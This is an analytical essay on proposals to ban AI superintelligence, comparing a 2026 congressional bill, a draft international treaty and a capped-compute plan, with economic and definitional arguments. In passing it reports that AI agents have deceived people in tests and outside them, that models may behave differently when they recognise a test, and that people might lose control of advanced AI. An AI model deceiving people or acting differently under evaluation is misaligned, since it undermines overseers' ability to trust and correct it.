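Even that figure comes from an organisation that campaigns for the prohibition, in a press release that omits the exact questions and the name of the polling firm. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous machine should be safe before anyone builds it. Support could well be lower if pollsters mentioned the possible drawbacks of a ban, such as delayed medicines or a lead for China. The result makes it plausible that most Americans would accept a conditional ban, but gives little indication of how firmly they would support it.

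Polls on AI in general also find more worry than enthusiasm. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. But Americans do not distrust all science and technology. About two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, and in late 2024 Pew found that roughly three-quarters had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest.

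The public is sometimes less worried about AI than the experts are. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert answered 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while the public answered 35 per cent. If alarm about AI came mainly from ignorance of it, the public's estimate ought to have been the highest.

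National averages can't show whether the people who worry about AI also distrust other technologies. The British psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway studied individuals and found that those who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI, while those who generally trusted others saw more benefit in it. So worry about AI goes with a wider distrust in some people, though in this study the distrust was of companies. The questionnaire covered ordinary uses of AI and did not mention superintelligence, so it can't show whether people who want superintelligence banned are more likely than others to oppose nuclear power or gene editing. Researchers could find out by asking the same people about superintelligence, nuclear power, gene editing and AI tools.

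## How much other technology a ban would stop

A person can favour every technology except superintelligence and still support a law that would stop much other technology. How much it would stop depends on its wording. Three proposals are detailed enough to check: a bill in the US Congress, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a plan by a physicist who wants to keep AI tools.

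### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy such a system.

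The first definition is much broader than the usual one, because a system would have to beat people at only most tasks, not essentially all. It is also unclear which people it would have to beat. Today's chatbots already translate, program and answer exam questions better than an average adult, so a prosecutor who used the average adult as the standard could argue that the best chatbots are superintelligent. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, no existing system comes close. But a future system could still qualify by beating the specialists in 51 fields out of 100, even if it failed in the rest.

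The definition used to be even broader. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the later press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed people across most domains.

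The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which means any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number, the training compute, for a typical language model with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is how many adjustable numbers the network contains, and *D* is how many tokens, or fragments of words, it is trained on. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would cost about $14 million. Few hospitals would spend that on a diagnostic program, but the leading AI companies spend far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice the bill's compute threshold.

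The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and accepting weak rules. After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

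Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems. Executives and others who recklessly broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

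Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This is the part of the bill most likely to affect other technology. AI agents have already deceived people, in tests and outside them, so a strict regulator might apply the ban to models now on sale. The ban might also cover a program that designs proteins for medicines, because it might help someone design a toxin, even though it has no prospect of becoming a superintelligence.

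The bill's sponsors do not seem to want it to stop other technology. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders told the Senate, "I am not a Luddite". But the sponsors' summary lists no exemption for medicine or any other field, and courts might read the law more broadly than its sponsors intend.

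The bill has not passed and was still in committee in the autumn. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to introduce it again in January 2027. He will then have a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. But that majority may not agree on a ban, and most bills need 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

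### A draft treaty and a plan for tools

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop more AI development than the bill would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training that uses more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Developers could add at most 10^23 operations of training to an existing model, and would have to report new training runs above 10^22 operations before starting them.

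To enforce these limits, members would monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Sixteen H100s have cost roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would visit many university laboratories as well as giant data centres.

The treaty would also restrict some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because such methods would soon make its limit on compute ineffective. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 in about two years. This is a sound reason for the restriction, but the same methods could also reduce the compute needed to train a tumour detector.

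People could keep using existing models. The treaty's authority could also permit larger training runs in fields it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, tries harder to protect useful AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would keep a protein predictor, which is highly capable in one field but neither general nor autonomous. The more of these properties a system has, the more evidence of safety he wants from its developers. If a system has all three, he wants its developers to be strictly liable for any harm it causes.

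Aguirre would also cap training a model at 10^27 operations and running one at 10^20 operations a second. His training cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's and a hundred times higher than the bill's threshold, although the bill would only pause training above its threshold, not ban it as he would.

The table applies each proposal to five kinds of AI.

| Kind of AI | The bill | The draft treaty | Aguirre's plan |
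|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Continues below 10^25, unless it could help design weapons | Continues below 10^24; needs permission above | Continues |
| Self-driving car | Continues below 10^25 | Continues below 10^24; needs permission above | Continues after safety approval |
| Today's chatbots | Stay in use at first; most makers later need a charter | Stay in use, with little further training | Stay in use under safety standards; capable agents face stricter ones |
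| General-purpose robot | Depends on its training compute and abilities | Continues below 10^24 | Continues while its intelligence is modest; much stricter rules after that |
| Larger general model | Paused, then needs approval; banned if it beats people in most domains | Banned above 10^24 | Allowed up to 10^27 with strong evidence of safety |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the best-known protein-structure program, with about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is less than 1/3,000 of the bill's threshold, and the treaty would not even require a report. But in 2024 EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a protein-design model it had trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations. That exceeds the treaty's limit, although ESM3 is nothing like a superintelligence. Officials could permit a model like it, but they would not have to.

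The hardest case is a general-purpose robot that can cook, mend a roof and look after a sick person, because its usefulness depends on being general and acting by itself. Aguirre's plan would allow it until it also became highly intelligent. Its owner would want it to be as clever as possible, so the rules would become stricter as the robot became more valuable.

None of the proposals would stop nuclear power, gene editing or rockets, and all would leave most present AI tools in use. But each would restrict many systems that fall short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much training would produce one. A law that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. By the standards of 2026, the restrictions are fairly narrow and would mostly affect the next general models.

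### Electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett thinks a ban could eventually hold back an enormous amount of other technology. If AI comes to drive most economic growth, he argues, pausing it now is like pausing electricity in 1880. Little would have seemed lost at the time, when electricity meant telegraphs and a few arc lamps, but the pause would also have blocked refrigerators, radio and computers. Someone who supports all technology except advanced AI may likewise be opposing most of what people would invent in the next century without knowing it.

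Whether AI could drive most growth depends on how well it can replace human labour. Economists often describe output with an equation such as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 27 per cent, since the extra machines have nobody to run them. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. An economy can build machines but not workers, so extra capital brings less and less, and incomes can keep growing only if technology improves.

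If AI systems and robots could do everything a worker does, the economy could build its own labour. Even without better technology, output would then grow each year by

*s*/*k* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *k* is the cost of the machines and AI workers needed for a year's output, measured in years of output, and *d* is the share of them that wears out each year. Suppose *s* is 24 per cent and *d* is 5 per cent. If *k* is 3, growth is 3 per cent a year, which is quite ordinary. If *k* is 1, it is 19 per cent, and the economy doubles every four years. So replacing workers is not enough for very fast growth, because the replacements also have to be cheap. If they did research as well, technology would improve faster and *k* would probably fall, so growth could accelerate until energy or materials ran short.

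The model assumes that AI can do both physical and office work, and that land, energy and regulators do not hold the economy back. If people still had to do some essential tasks, those tasks would limit the rest of the economy, just as the unautomated tenth of research would limit the other nine tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such limits, and therefore much slower growth.

Barnett's comparison is strongest if the model is right, but AI would also be most dangerous in that case. AI drives most growth in the model because it can do nearly everything people do without their help, which is also why people might lose control of it. Electricity was different because a generator could replace a steam engine, but not the people who decided what to do with the power. The comparison therefore shows how much people might give up by banning advanced AI, but not that a ban would be wrong.

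### Delayed or lost

Supporters of a ban reply that existing AI would keep spreading. Companies have had capable language models for only a few years and may need decades to use them fully, as factories did with electric motors. Even if larger models were halted, there would be plenty of work left in fitting present ones into hospitals, schools and offices. A closer parallel to the ban would be an 1880 limit on the size of generators that left lamps and motors on sale. Barnett could fairly answer that a strict enough limit would have prevented the national grid.

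They can also reply that a temporary ban only delays the gains. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and a law postpones this by ten years. From then on, people would be less than half as rich at any given date as they would have been without the law. But they would reach any given level of wealth only about eight years later, because the economy would also have grown during the wait. Both figures describe the same delay, so opponents of a ban can cite the first and supporters the second.

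People who die during the delay, whose numbers Bostrom emphasises, miss out on the gain, but a delay of a few years hardly matters for later generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who wants as many good future lives as possible.

This reply works only for a temporary ban. The treaty is meant to last until people can develop AI safely, and Aguirre would let countries agree to raise his cap. Sanders and Casar call their ban on superintelligence permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but the bill as written would give up the benefits of superintelligence rather than delay them. Anyone who defends the bill has to argue that those benefits will never be worth the danger, or admit that the ban is meant to last only until people change their minds.

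A delay could also be dangerous if advanced AI would protect people from other catastrophes. It might design vaccines within days of an outbreak or find weaknesses in a power grid before an enemy did. Toby Ord's estimates imply a risk of roughly 7 per cent over a century from dangers other than AI. If that risk is spread evenly and a superintelligence would remove all of it at once, a ten-year delay adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk. The delay would still make people safer overall if it reduced the risk from AI from Ord's 10 per cent to below 9.3 per cent.

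The superforecasters' lower estimates imply that other dangers add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk in a decade, though they also think there is much less danger from AI to reduce. Some of the protection against these other dangers could come from tools that all three proposals would allow, such as programs that detect new germs. It is harder to see how a machine would prevent nuclear war without governments obeying it, which is much of what people fear.

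### Defining a forbidden machine

Lawmakers have struggled to define far simpler machines. American law has restricted machine guns since 1934, and the definition covers weapons that fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court held that this definition does not cover a rifle fitted with a bump stock, an attachment that lets it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The law has still been useful for ninety years, so an imperfect definition is not a decisive reason to reject a ban.

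A mistake about superintelligence could be much worse, though, and a banned system is harder to recognise. Regulators can examine a gun before anyone fires it, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Users also turn chatbots into agents by connecting them to other software. The sponsors' early summary tried to address this by covering systems that someone could easily modify. That would have closed a loophole, but it would also have made a developer's guilt depend on what other people could do with the product.

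Another approach is to forbid a specific activity. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement without human input. This is a better target than intelligence in general, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't require self-improving AI. But AI companies already use coding agents heavily in their research, with varying human supervision. If a researcher approved a thousand changes a day without reading them, a court would have to decide whether that counted as human input.

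Training compute is easier to measure, and a company can calculate it before training starts. LawAI, a research institute that commented on a California report about advanced models, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter. It recommends combining them with exemptions and tiered requirements, and having a capable body update them. According to Congress Docket, another Senate bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher than Sanders and Casar's, and would let Congress approve a different definition proposed by the energy secretary. The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes long-term autonomous operation, which is more closely related than training compute to what makes a system hard to control.

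Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, because dangerous models may fall below it as training methods improve, and developers of harmless models may exceed it as chips get cheaper. Regulators therefore have to lower the limit for general systems and raise it, or grant exemptions, for specialised ones. They can do this only by judging what each system is for and what it can do, and the threshold was supposed to make that unnecessary.

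### Standards and rising limits

Some people would not set a permanent limit on AI capability. OpenAI's plan would raise the limits as developers demonstrated their safeguards. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared safety standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. He also said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

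Limits that regulators raise in stages would probably block fewer useful technologies than a ban. A regulator could approve a better medical model without deciding whether it was superintelligent, and could stop raising the limit when there wasn't enough evidence that a higher one was safe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also wants "a more measured approach" than the Sanders bill. Casar answers that companies in other industries don't set their own rules according to how much risk they are willing to take. He is right about voluntary promises, but legally binding limits would meet his objection.

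It is hard to decide what counts as a demonstration of safety, since models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. If regulators demanded very strong evidence, the limits might stop rising and become a ban in practice, but if they accepted weak evidence, companies would do more paperwork and otherwise go on much as before. Companies whose valuations depend on further breakthroughs will push for the weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that the gap between OpenAI's plan and a permanent ban matters enormously to them.

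### If AI turns out to be normal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They say that restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and make society depend on a handful of systems, so a flaw in one of them would affect everyone. Fewer people would be able to study the technology or use it for defence, and the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor do expect from AI, such as inequality, could grow.

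Zvi argues that people sceptical of superintelligence have little reason to mind a ban on it. This is a fair defence of the Statement on Superintelligence, which covers only superintelligence, but not of the draft treaty. Even if superintelligence were impossible, the treaty would cap training at a twentieth of the computing power GPT-4 is estimated to have used and put inspectors in university laboratories. The bill's pause would also affect ordinary models immediately.

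Lawmakers could reduce the damage to other technology by setting the threshold well above what specialised tools need, clearly exempting those tools, and ending any pause on a set date unless Congress votes to extend it. Each of these changes would also make it easier to build something dangerous by accident or by cheating. Someone who thinks the next large model might kill everyone will find that added risk unacceptable, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to the ban.
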